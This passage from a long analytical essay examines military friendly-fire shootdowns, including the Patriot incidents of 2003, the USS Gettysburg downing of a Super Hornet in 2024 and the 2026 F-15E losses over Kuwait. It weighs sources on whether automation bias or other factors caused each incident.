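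US Central Command concluded that a transponder failure had caused Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and it found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its procedures. Each side had some interest in blaming the other's equipment. But the British account explains more, because an IFF failure alone only leaves an aircraft unidentified, and Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile because it also met the battery's criteria for one.

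### The F-16

About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing*, a scholarly article on software's role in military accidents, dates the incident to 25 March and states that the pilot destroyed the battery. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* places it two days after 22 March, which is 24 March, and reports only damage to the radar.

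The Patriot crew did not fire, so the incident is not evidence that they trusted a wrong classification. It belongs with the other two because it suggests that pilots distrusted Patriot. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots were tracking because the radars so often locked on to friendly aircraft. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down a week after this incident, had written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", Riggs reported.

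Whether this distrust influenced the F-16 pilot is uncertain. The Defense Science Board wrote that he believed the battery was an enemy missile system. If so, he failed to recognise it as a Patriot, rather than deciding that a Patriot was dangerous. His mistake would then resemble those of the Patriot crews, since he too had to judge from a radar signal whether something was about to kill him.

Distrust also did little to help pilots decide what to do. Even a pilot who knew that friendly radars often locked on by mistake had to guess whether a particular radar was friendly and whether its crew would fire. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, pilots could not assume that a friendly battery would hold its fire.

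### Ghost tracks before the F/A-18

Patriot crews in Kuwait had been seeing false missiles for weeks before the invasion. At one headquarters, Riggs and his team of journalists watched soldiers follow the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the journalists they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the symbols were ghost tracks, displayed where there was no aircraft.

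The battalion tried to find the cause of the false tracks. One officer wrote daily reports about them, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer on site could not get the system to reproduce the tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. According to an internal Army report, which the Army posted on a public website by mistake, a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion. Nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

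The usual explanation is interference between radars. A radar measures an object's distance by timing how long a pulse's echo takes to return. If a neighbouring radar is following the same aircraft, the first radar may pick up echoes of the neighbour's pulses. The timing is then meaningless, and the computer may place an object where there is none. A series of such errors could form a track that seems to move as fast as a ballistic missile. According to *Machine Failing*, this happened when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

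In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, suggested that the computers might also have matched false targets to real aircraft nearby, so that crews saw a missile where there was a plane. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

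Postol and Pike were outsiders who inferred a cause from limited evidence. But Hawley, who worked for the Army, also attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference. The trainer's failure to reproduce the ghosts is also consistent with interference, since an effect that depends on several radars might not appear in one battery's training software. As *Machine Failing* points out, interference does not explain the Tornado shootdown, because the computer was tracking a real aircraft and mislabeled it.

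### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18 after a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north through the area. Before the war, intelligence officers had told one of the Patriot battalions to expect heavy chemical missile attacks there.

The table below shows what followed. It combines Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), with Riggs's account. Riggs's sources identified the battery that fired as Echo Battery, which appears to be the second battery in Central Command's account.

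| Unit | What its crew saw | What its crew did |
|---|---|---|
| First battery | A track they took for an Iraqi missile | Reported it to the battalion command post |
| Command post | The missile track, and a second track labelled unknown | Confirmed the missile and ordered the launchers made ready |
| Echo Battery, nearer the front | A missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position | Made the launchers ready, after which two missiles left them |
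| Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south | The other F/A-18, whose symbol changed from unknown to ballistic missile | Examined the flight data and held fire |

Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile. Riggs's sources add that the symbol looked highly credible and did not resemble any of the earlier false tracks, which the crews had learned to distrust.

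Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same error at the same time. If the radars were interfering with each other, both batteries could easily have made the same error, and the second report would have added very little to the first. The operators had no obvious way to discover this from a symbol indicating that several batteries were tracking the missile.

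#### What a check would have found

According to Riggs, Echo's crew could check the classification by pressing a tab for "track amplification data", which showed whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could do so.

The check might have saved White, depending on what the track was, and accounts of that differ. Central Command and the Defense Science Board both say that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself. In that case, the data would probably have shown an aircraft's speed. Hawley describes a false track with no missile behind it. The screen could then have shown a missile's speed, and a careful operator might have become more confident in the error.

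MIT Technology Review reported that two PAC-3s killed White. The PAC-3 is a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it directly, and it switches on its own seeker as it approaches. Hawley thinks the seekers found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's nearby F/A-18 instead. Postol similarly argued that two of the missiles fired at friendly aircraft had made large course corrections to reach them. Such corrections would make sense if the computer had sent the missiles towards a point where there was nothing to hit, although the magazine did not explain how Postol knew their paths.

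Postol's other suggestion, that false targets became attached to real aircraft, can partly reconcile these versions. The screen would show a missile, but the track would come from an aircraft, and the recorded path could differ from the one the aircraft flew. Alpha Battery's experience fits this explanation best. Its crew saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to that of a ballistic missile, but something in the flight data led them to hold fire despite orders to launch. Alpha was further from the supposed threat than Echo and had more time. If Riggs's sources are right, a check could expose at least one of these false missiles, but Echo's data may not have been as clear.

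#### The order to make the launchers ready

Commanders had changed the firing procedure after the Tornado shootdown. Patriot's computer remained in automatic mode, but batteries now kept their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target. In principle, standby was a safeguard because a person had to act before any launch.

The safeguard failed because the tactical director, who controlled the battle from the command post, apparently did not realize that making the launchers ready would cause one to fire. According to Hawley, he ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. The second look had to come before his order, but he seems to have expected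 to be able to take it afterwards.

Central Command's findings support much of this account. In the passage that NBC News quoted, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two interceptors then launched. The investigators added that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how. The Washington Post, paraphrasing the same summary, wrote that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles, but the quoted passage contains no such order. The quotation comes from a republished copy of the NBC story, so its exact wording calls for some caution. However, Riggs had described the same sequence ten months earlier, in which an officer told Echo to bring up its launchers and an automated launch followed.

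Most likely, then, a person ordered the launchers made ready and the software fired the missiles. The tactical director's intention is less clear. Central Command also wrote that the command post's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to shoot. Hawley had spoken to the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but he published his account in 2017 and was openly sympathetic to the crew. The automatic launch took the decision away from the staff unless they had already decided to fire, in which case it removed only the last few seconds in which they could have changed their minds.

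#### After the launch

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement once the missiles were in the air, when it thought there was enough evidence to justify an abort. Hawley dismissed this as hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. UPI (2003) reported that White radioed that he could see two missiles and was dead six seconds later. NBC News put the interval between launch and impact at less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, reject a track that two batteries and his own command post had confirmed, and get an abort command to the missiles. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

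The following day, according to Riggs, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The software was still producing the same kind of error, but losing one pilot had evidently made the crew more cautious.

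The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units did not launch another missile during the war.

### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements (18 per cent), while *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements (25 per cent). The counts differ because only the second includes the F-16 incident, which adds one error and one engagement. The other 11 engagements are nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles, plus the Tornado and the F/A-18.

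The lower figure is better for most purposes, because Patriot did not fire at the F-16 and was itself the target in that incident. Three is the right number for counting how often misidentification involving Patriot led one allied unit to attack another. CBS News counted this way a few days after White's death, when it called his loss the third known time that Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy. Hawley is also slightly wrong to call all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

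Counting individual missiles gives a lower rate again. The White House budget chief said the United States had fired 22 Patriots during the war, according to NBC News. If one hit the Tornado and two hit the F/A-18, 14 per cent of the missiles hit friendly aircraft. The rate is lower because crews could fire more than one interceptor at the same target. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites an official who said four PAC-3s had destroyed two Iraqi missiles.

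Eleven engagements are too few for any of these percentages to reliably predict how Patriot would perform in another war. If they were a random sample of Patriot's performance under such conditions, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the fratricide rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The shootdowns were rare relative to the opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could produce a shootdown. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If he was right, the crews held fire on almost all of them.

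The 18 per cent figure is the share of Patriot's engagements in which the target turned out to be friendly. It cannot measure how often operators accepted a false classification, because it leaves out every false track that a crew doubted or ignored. Nobody has published a count of those tracks or a record of what the crews did about each one.

### The Defense Science Board's verdict

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq to be "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the Board thought the ninth engagement was probably one too. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. The Board issued the full report, which is secret, in January 2005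 and posted the summary on its website in early March, according to SpaceNews.

The Board acknowledged that these were in some respects easier targets than those Patriot had faced in 1991. They were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had. But they also had a short range, and Patriot had to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

The favourable verdict covered only missile defence. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, though its units were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The two aircraft it shot down were therefore not among its assigned targets, and the units could fire at them only because the computer had labelled them as missiles.

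The Board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that a lasting fix had never received enough support. It recommended fixing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe return corridors for aircraft.

This finding fits the Tornado much better than the F/A-18. A Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado, but a false track has no transponder to query. Neither Hawley nor Riggs mentions whether anyone sent an IFF query to White's aircraft, so it is unclear whether better IFF would have changed the outcome. A safe corridor might have protected the Tornado on its way home, but it would have protected White less if interceptors fired at a false track could lock on to a nearby aircraft.

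The second shortfall was poor sharing of information. The Board observed that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the communication links and software to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, though people tended to assume that this happened. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. The Tornado shootdown is the clearest example. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command post did exchange information, and this made the error worse. More links would have helped there only if they had brought in data from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

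The third shortfall concerned Patriot itself. The Board concluded that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the war because they suited heavy missile attacks and left most of the process to the computer. The Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. MIT Technology Review also read the report as a complaint that the United States had deployed too many batteries, but the public summary gives the size of the deployment only as a reason why rare failures could add up.

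A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Board's report had confirmed that the system performed as designed. This is a fair description of the Tornado incident, in which the computer applied its criteria as programmed, but it does little to defend the criteria. It is much less convincing for the F/A-18, because the system displayed missiles that did not exist. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the same publication that operators had too much confidence in the system's choice of targets. He thought they could take a larger part in the decision to fire without adding much time.

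Coyle's proposal seems more practical for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited longer. In the F/A-18 case, Echo's crew believed that a missile would hit them within seconds, and the launchers fired before they could read the data. To give that crew a real part in the decision, the Army would have had to separate making a launcher ready from allowing it to fire.

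## USS Gettysburg, 2024, and the Kuwait shootdowns, 2026

Early on 22 December 2024 local time (late on 21 December GMT), the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea as it was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was one of the carrier's escorts, so this was friendly fire, unlike the shootdown of the Iranian airliner. Both crew members ejected and survived.

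The Navy published its command investigation on 4 December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the 152-page report, according to Air Force Times. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, as well as the names of those responsible and any punishments they received.

### The return to the carrier

The Gettysburg's captain directed air defence for the carrier Truman and its escorts. Investigators found that his ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and it had returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown. The Navy had also cut an earlier joint exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

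On 21 December the strike group made its first attack on the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning it. Investigators found that various members of the watch team in the combat information center did not understand the timing of the attack, how the jets would return, or how the Houthis might respond. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*), so the crew had good reason to expect more.

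Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore knew that the plan for friendly aircraft had changed, but observers on his ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed when several were still returning.

Between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT, the Gettysburg fired an SM-2, its standard anti-aircraft missile, at each of two Super Hornets. The crew of the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, thought the missile was chasing a drone until the missile turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. Their pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser also targeted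 a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

AP reported that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. If so, somebody aboard may have recognised the mistake within about a minute. The second jet's crew saw the motor burn out before the missile passed them, but could not tell whether anyone on the ship had intervened.

### What the sensors and data links showed

An Aegis ship has several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that night most were degraded at once. The table below combines The War Zone's and Air Force Times' accounts of the investigation.

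| Source of information | What it normally provides | Condition on the night |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | Position, speed and altitude of each track | Crew had reduced its coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| IFF | Encrypted replies from friendly aircraft | Faulty, but the watch on duty did not know |
| Link 16, a military data network | Friendly aircraft's own reports of position and identity | Down for about three hours that evening, with other losses in the preceding days |
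| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A second view of the airspace | Radar problems |
| Voice radio | Warnings and corrections from other units | Some messages unacknowledged, ceasefire calls ignored or unheard |

The long Link 16 outage ended just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot explain the error on its own. Investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their location and identity. This fault could have kept the jets' identities off the cruiser's screens even while the network was running.

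The IFF problems were worse. Crew members described several intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies on the display and missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that friendly aircraft now use. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems averaged 11 breakdowns a day, but does not name the account it came from, so the figure deserves little weight. More importantly, the people on watch thought the equipment was working, when a broken IFF could make a friendly jet and a cruise missile look the same.

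The fault may also have defeated a built-in safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and cannot fire at a track that gives a valid reply. If IFF fails and a friendly aircraft's reply doesn't get through, the system allows the launch and gives the crew no sign that the check did not work.

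### Who recognised the jets

The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble at 23:25, when its lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "bittersweet", but by the time commanders understood what was happening, it was too late to help.

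The lawyer's observation suggests that a correct identification was available elsewhere in the strike group while the cruiser was firing. The identification came too late to save the first jet, because the cruiser began firing in the same minute. An immediate order might have stopped the second missile.

Eyer says three people had identified a jet as friendly before the shootdown. One operator on the Gettysburg received a Mode 5 reply from it. A second recognised its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but Eyer thinks she was not forceful or persistent enough for anyone to take notice.

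Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report, relied on unnamed sources, and openly suspected the Navy of scapegoating captains. The investigation later supported part of his account. He had described faults in the handling of Mode 5 replies and position reports, and investigators found problems with both. The stories of the three individuals are less well supported, because neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times mentions them in its account of the findings.

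If an operator did receive a Mode 5 reply, the helicopter landing may explain how the ship lost that information. Eyer says the crew shut down a large segment of the radar to protect the helicopter, then detected the jet again and labelled it a "Vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. A new track would not necessarily carry over the old one's identity. An aircraft that suddenly appears close to the carrier during a missile attack also looks more like a missile than one the crew has followed for an hour. According to The Aviationist, the watch in the combat information center was changing around then, so anyone who had seen the reply may no longer have been at the console.

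### Whose label it was

The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", but the team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the investigators. This suggests that the crew made the hostile identification themselves. It is unclear whether a computer rule or an operator assigned the "unknown" label, but it did not mean "missile". The crew lacked reliable identification data and relied on what they expected to see. Their error therefore differed from those of 2003, when operators accepted a machine's classification, and 1988, when the crew misreported correct data.

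Eyer says that during such an attack the ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If that was the instruction, a missing friendly label was almost enough to make a track a target, whereas an "unknown" label would normally be a reason to keep checking. The crew therefore needed working equipment to produce the friendly labels.

This helps explain why investigators accused the crew of relying too much on technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the fault as over-reliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's systems. Air Force Times quotes a more specific finding, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Rather than accepting a wrong classification, the crew seem to have trusted the display to be complete, and so assumed that a friendly aircraft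 would have shown up as one.

It is harder to say how unreasonable this trust was. IFF had failed often enough for several crew members to describe the faults to investigators, so the crew had reason to doubt it. But the watch on duty did not know that it had failed that night, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Eyer adds that the Navy's engineers delivered the software with serious faults and did not tell the crew about them.

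### What the investigators blamed

Hakimzadeh's investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control. According to Task & Purpose, they concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

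The verdict is much harsher than the one on Rogers in 1988, partly because Hodges's investigators asked what information was available to him, while Rogers's superiors asked whether he had acted reasonably on what he knew. Rogers might have fared worse under the test applied to Hodges, since his ship's consoles showed the airliner climbing. The redactions make it hard to tell which piece of information should have stopped Hodges.

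The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes the IFF malfunction.

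The Navy's later spending suggests that equipment problems contributed to the shootdown. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and another official said that the IFF problem was "across the board" rather than confined to cruisers. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Because it pursued the repairs and retraining together, its response doesn't show whether equipment or training was the more important cause.

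### What recurred and what was new

Several of the failures on the Gettysburg had also occurred in earlier shootdowns. Like the Vincennes crew in 1988, the crew was under attack and had a poor grasp of which aircraft should be in the air. One officer's doubt on the Vincennes had not changed the outcome, and investigators found that people on the Gettysburg failed to voice concerns or to press them. As in the Tornado case, an IFF fault unknown to its users made a friendly aircraft look like a missile.

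The main IFF fault in 2024 was on the Gettysburg, the ship that fired. A fault on the ship endangers every friendly aircraft that comes near, rather than just the one with a bad transponder. The Gettysburg targeted three friendly aircraft within a short time.

The Gettysburg had the kind of data links that the Defense Science Board had found missing in 2003, but they were unreliable, and the crew did not know how unreliable. A crew with a faulty link can mistake a partial picture for a full one because, unlike a crew with no link, it may not know that it is missing information.

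### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

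Reporters soon pointed to a fighter rather than the ground-based missile battery that "air defences" had suggested. The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The War Zone, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm this independently but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. Sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

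The type of missile is less certain, and officials had not confirmed it. Analysts cited in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* thought the damage could have come from short-range heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Because all three crews survived, some observers also suspected missiles smaller than those a ground battery would fire.

A Kuwaiti fighter is therefore the most likely shooter, although the evidence comes from anonymous sources and an interpretation of the damage. Central Command said in March that it was investigating, but it does not appear to have published its findings. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) later still described the incident only as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

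The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the pilot's failure to identify the F-15Es the most important open question, since both types of aircraft carry IFF. The equipment might have failed, the two air forces might have been using incompatible codes, the pilot might not have sent a query, or he might have ignored a correct reply. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and the public evidence does not favour any of them.

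New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* uses the case as a warning about AI, while acknowledging that the cause may not be known soon. The public evidence doesn't support that warning, because it doesn't show what information the pilot's systems gave him or what contrary evidence he had. The case is evidence that allied forces still struggle to identify each other's aircraft in crowded airspace, but not of automation bias.

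## How far automation bias explains the shootdowns

The public evidence on the Kuwait shootdowns is too thin to test for automation bias, but more is known about the Vincennes, the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Gettysburg. Automation bias explains a shootdown only if three things are true:

1. The machine's output was wrong.
2. Better evidence was available to the crew.
3. The crew would have acted differently without the output.

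The first condition rules out cases in which the machine was right and the crew went against it. The second separates bias from bad information, because a crew that relies on a wrong reading when it has nothing better is misinformed rather than biased. Evidence counts as "better" if it deserved more weight than the computer's output, and as "available" if the crew could have got it in time. The third condition concerns cause, since a crew can trust a computer far too much and still fire for other reasons.

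| Case | Was the output wrong? | Did the crew have better evidence? | Would they have acted differently without the output? | Does automation bias explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No. The system showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF code | Yes, on their own consoles | No wrong output to remove; Crowe thought the F-14 label made no difference | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes. Patriot labelled an aircraft as a missile | None that anyone has shown | Yes | Probably not; the crew was misinformed |
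| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes. Patriot showed a missile that did not exist | Perhaps, in the track data | Yes, though the software fired | In part |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Incomplete: no friendly label on friendly jets | Probably, but redactions hide much of it | Unclear | Possibly |

### The Tornado crew: biased or misinformed?

The Tornado case clearly meets the first and third conditions. The missile label was wrong, and without it the crew would have had no reason or authority to fire.

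As far as anyone has shown, the second condition was not met, because the crew had no better evidence in front of them to ignore. Their one quick check, an IFF query, got no answer. More time or a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped, but they could not safely wait and lacked the equipment to get that picture.

The Patriot crew may well have fired without any automation bias, because an unbiased crew with the same console and the same minute to decide could have done the same. An unbiased crew might have reasoned that friendly aircraft flew home past the batteries every day, so a descending track was more likely to be one of them than an Iraqi missile. But to judge how much weight to give that reasoning, they would have needed to know how often Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles, which their training had not covered. The Army had access to this better evidence, but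 the crew did not.

This verdict could change if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, like the one that shot down the F/A-18, could call up the target's speed and had time to read it. They may then have had evidence against the computer's classification. Even so, the speed might not have settled the matter, because it was among the computer's criteria and the Tornado had met them.

Hawley diagnoses automation bias in the Patriot force, but he was not trying to reconstruct the individual shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the work, already had the boards of inquiry's accounts of the incidents and wanted to know how the Army's air-defence branch had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley calls the resulting model "explanatory in a broad, conceptual manner" and contrasts it with a step-by-step account of what operators did. He also accepts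 that, in one sense, the operators did what the Army had trained them to do.

Vane had told Hawley's team at the outset that he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation", and their finding matched his concern. That does not make it wrong, and the team also read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched training. But the finding is about an organisation, so it cannot establish what a particular crew overlooked in one minute.

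### The F/A-18: a false missile and an unintended launch

The F/A-18 shootdown is the strongest of the four cases for automation bias. The crews had seen false missiles for weeks, so they had a general reason to doubt the next one. They also had the track data, although nobody knows whether it would have shown an aircraft's speed or a missile's.

Alpha Battery held fire on the other F/A-18 that night, which shows that a Patriot crew could doubt a missile symbol and act on that doubt. The comparison is rough because Alpha had more time and perhaps clearer data.

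The command post also had some reason to believe the symbol, because two batteries had reported the same missile and nothing showed that they might share an error. Its staff may have given the reports too much weight, or about as much as a careful person would have.

Automation bias could therefore explain why the command post believed the missile was real, but it does not explain the launch. If the tactical director did not realise that his order would make a launcher fire, his error was mode confusion, a mistake about what the machine will do next. An officer could make that mistake without trusting the display.

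### The Gettysburg: trusting a missing reply

The test applies less clearly to the Gettysburg because the ship's screens never labeled the jets as missiles. If the crew relied on the system too much, they did so by drawing conclusions from what it did not display.

This resembles an omission error, since the crew failed to hold fire because the automation did not label the aircraft as friendly. But a missing alert usually leads people to do nothing, whereas here the missing label helped start an attack.

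The watch on duty did not know that IFF was faulty, although better evidence existed elsewhere on the ship and in the strike group. Had they known, they might have waited, or they might still have fired at an unidentified object close to the carrier. Because so much of the investigation is redacted, automation bias remains only a possible explanation.

### Did anyone challenge the computer on the Vincennes?

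In the popular account of the Vincennes shootdown, which appeared within weeks, the computer misidentified the airliner and the crew acted on the error. Zimmerman (1988), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers* that the ship's computers used artificial intelligence programs to sort the radar data, classified the Airbus as hostile and reported this to the captain. He was writing before Fogarty had reported, and said only that the computer system "may have" misled the captain.

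P. W. Singer, who writes about military robotics, could draw on the published inquiry two decades later. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), an essay about his book *Wired for War*, says that none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew "was willing to challenge the computer's wisdom". *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from the book in Wilson Quarterly, says that not one of them "challenged the computer's wisdom". In both versions, Singer blames an on-screen icon that he says the computer produced and that made the airliner look like an F-14.

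The inquiry contradicts this on the main point, since crew members announced the F-14 and typed the label. The computer had not identified the aircraft, so the officer who called out that it might be commercial was questioning his colleagues' identification.

Singer adds that the ship could fire without asking a superior only because the Navy trusted Aegis more than an ordinary ship. The Vincennes did ask, and the task force commander agreed. In his endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe describes the authority to fire in self-defence as a general one, given to commanders in the Gulf after Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987.

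Singer also writes that "the hard data" showed the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was not a fighter, but that they trusted the computer more. Those data were the aircraft's course, speed and transponder signal, which came from the ship's radar and computers, so the crew went against the machine by disregarding them. Singer's reading fits the Patriot cases better, though he describes the human role in all three shootdowns as no more than a veto, which is true only of the F/A-18. On the Vincennes the captain had to turn a key, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves.

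In their 2024 case study of Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues disagree with Singer and conclude that the automation worked and the crew mistakenly went against it. Their account is closer to the facts than Singer's, except for their claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. They write cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the information.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) omit this caution in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a later paper with the same lead author. They write that the crew rejected the system's correct output, and they use the case to illustrate the harm that algorithm aversion can do. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated recommendation in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

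But neither the coordinator who reported the descent nor the air-threat adviser appears to have read the altitude on his console, and they could not have rejected a reading they had not noticed. Rogers generally left the consoles to his operators, who he said were better trained to read them. The U.S. Department of Defense report gives no sign that anyone compared the computer's altitude with the spoken one and preferred the spoken one.

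The crew were responding mostly to each other, not to the machine as Singer and Kahn's co-authors both assume. Crist wrote that Rogers exercised "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the commander objects, and that this increased his reliance on his adviser. The arrangement is much like supervisory control, except that the captain was supervising people. Like a Patriot operator, he received a confident recommendation late and had little time to check the basis for it.

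### The F-14 label

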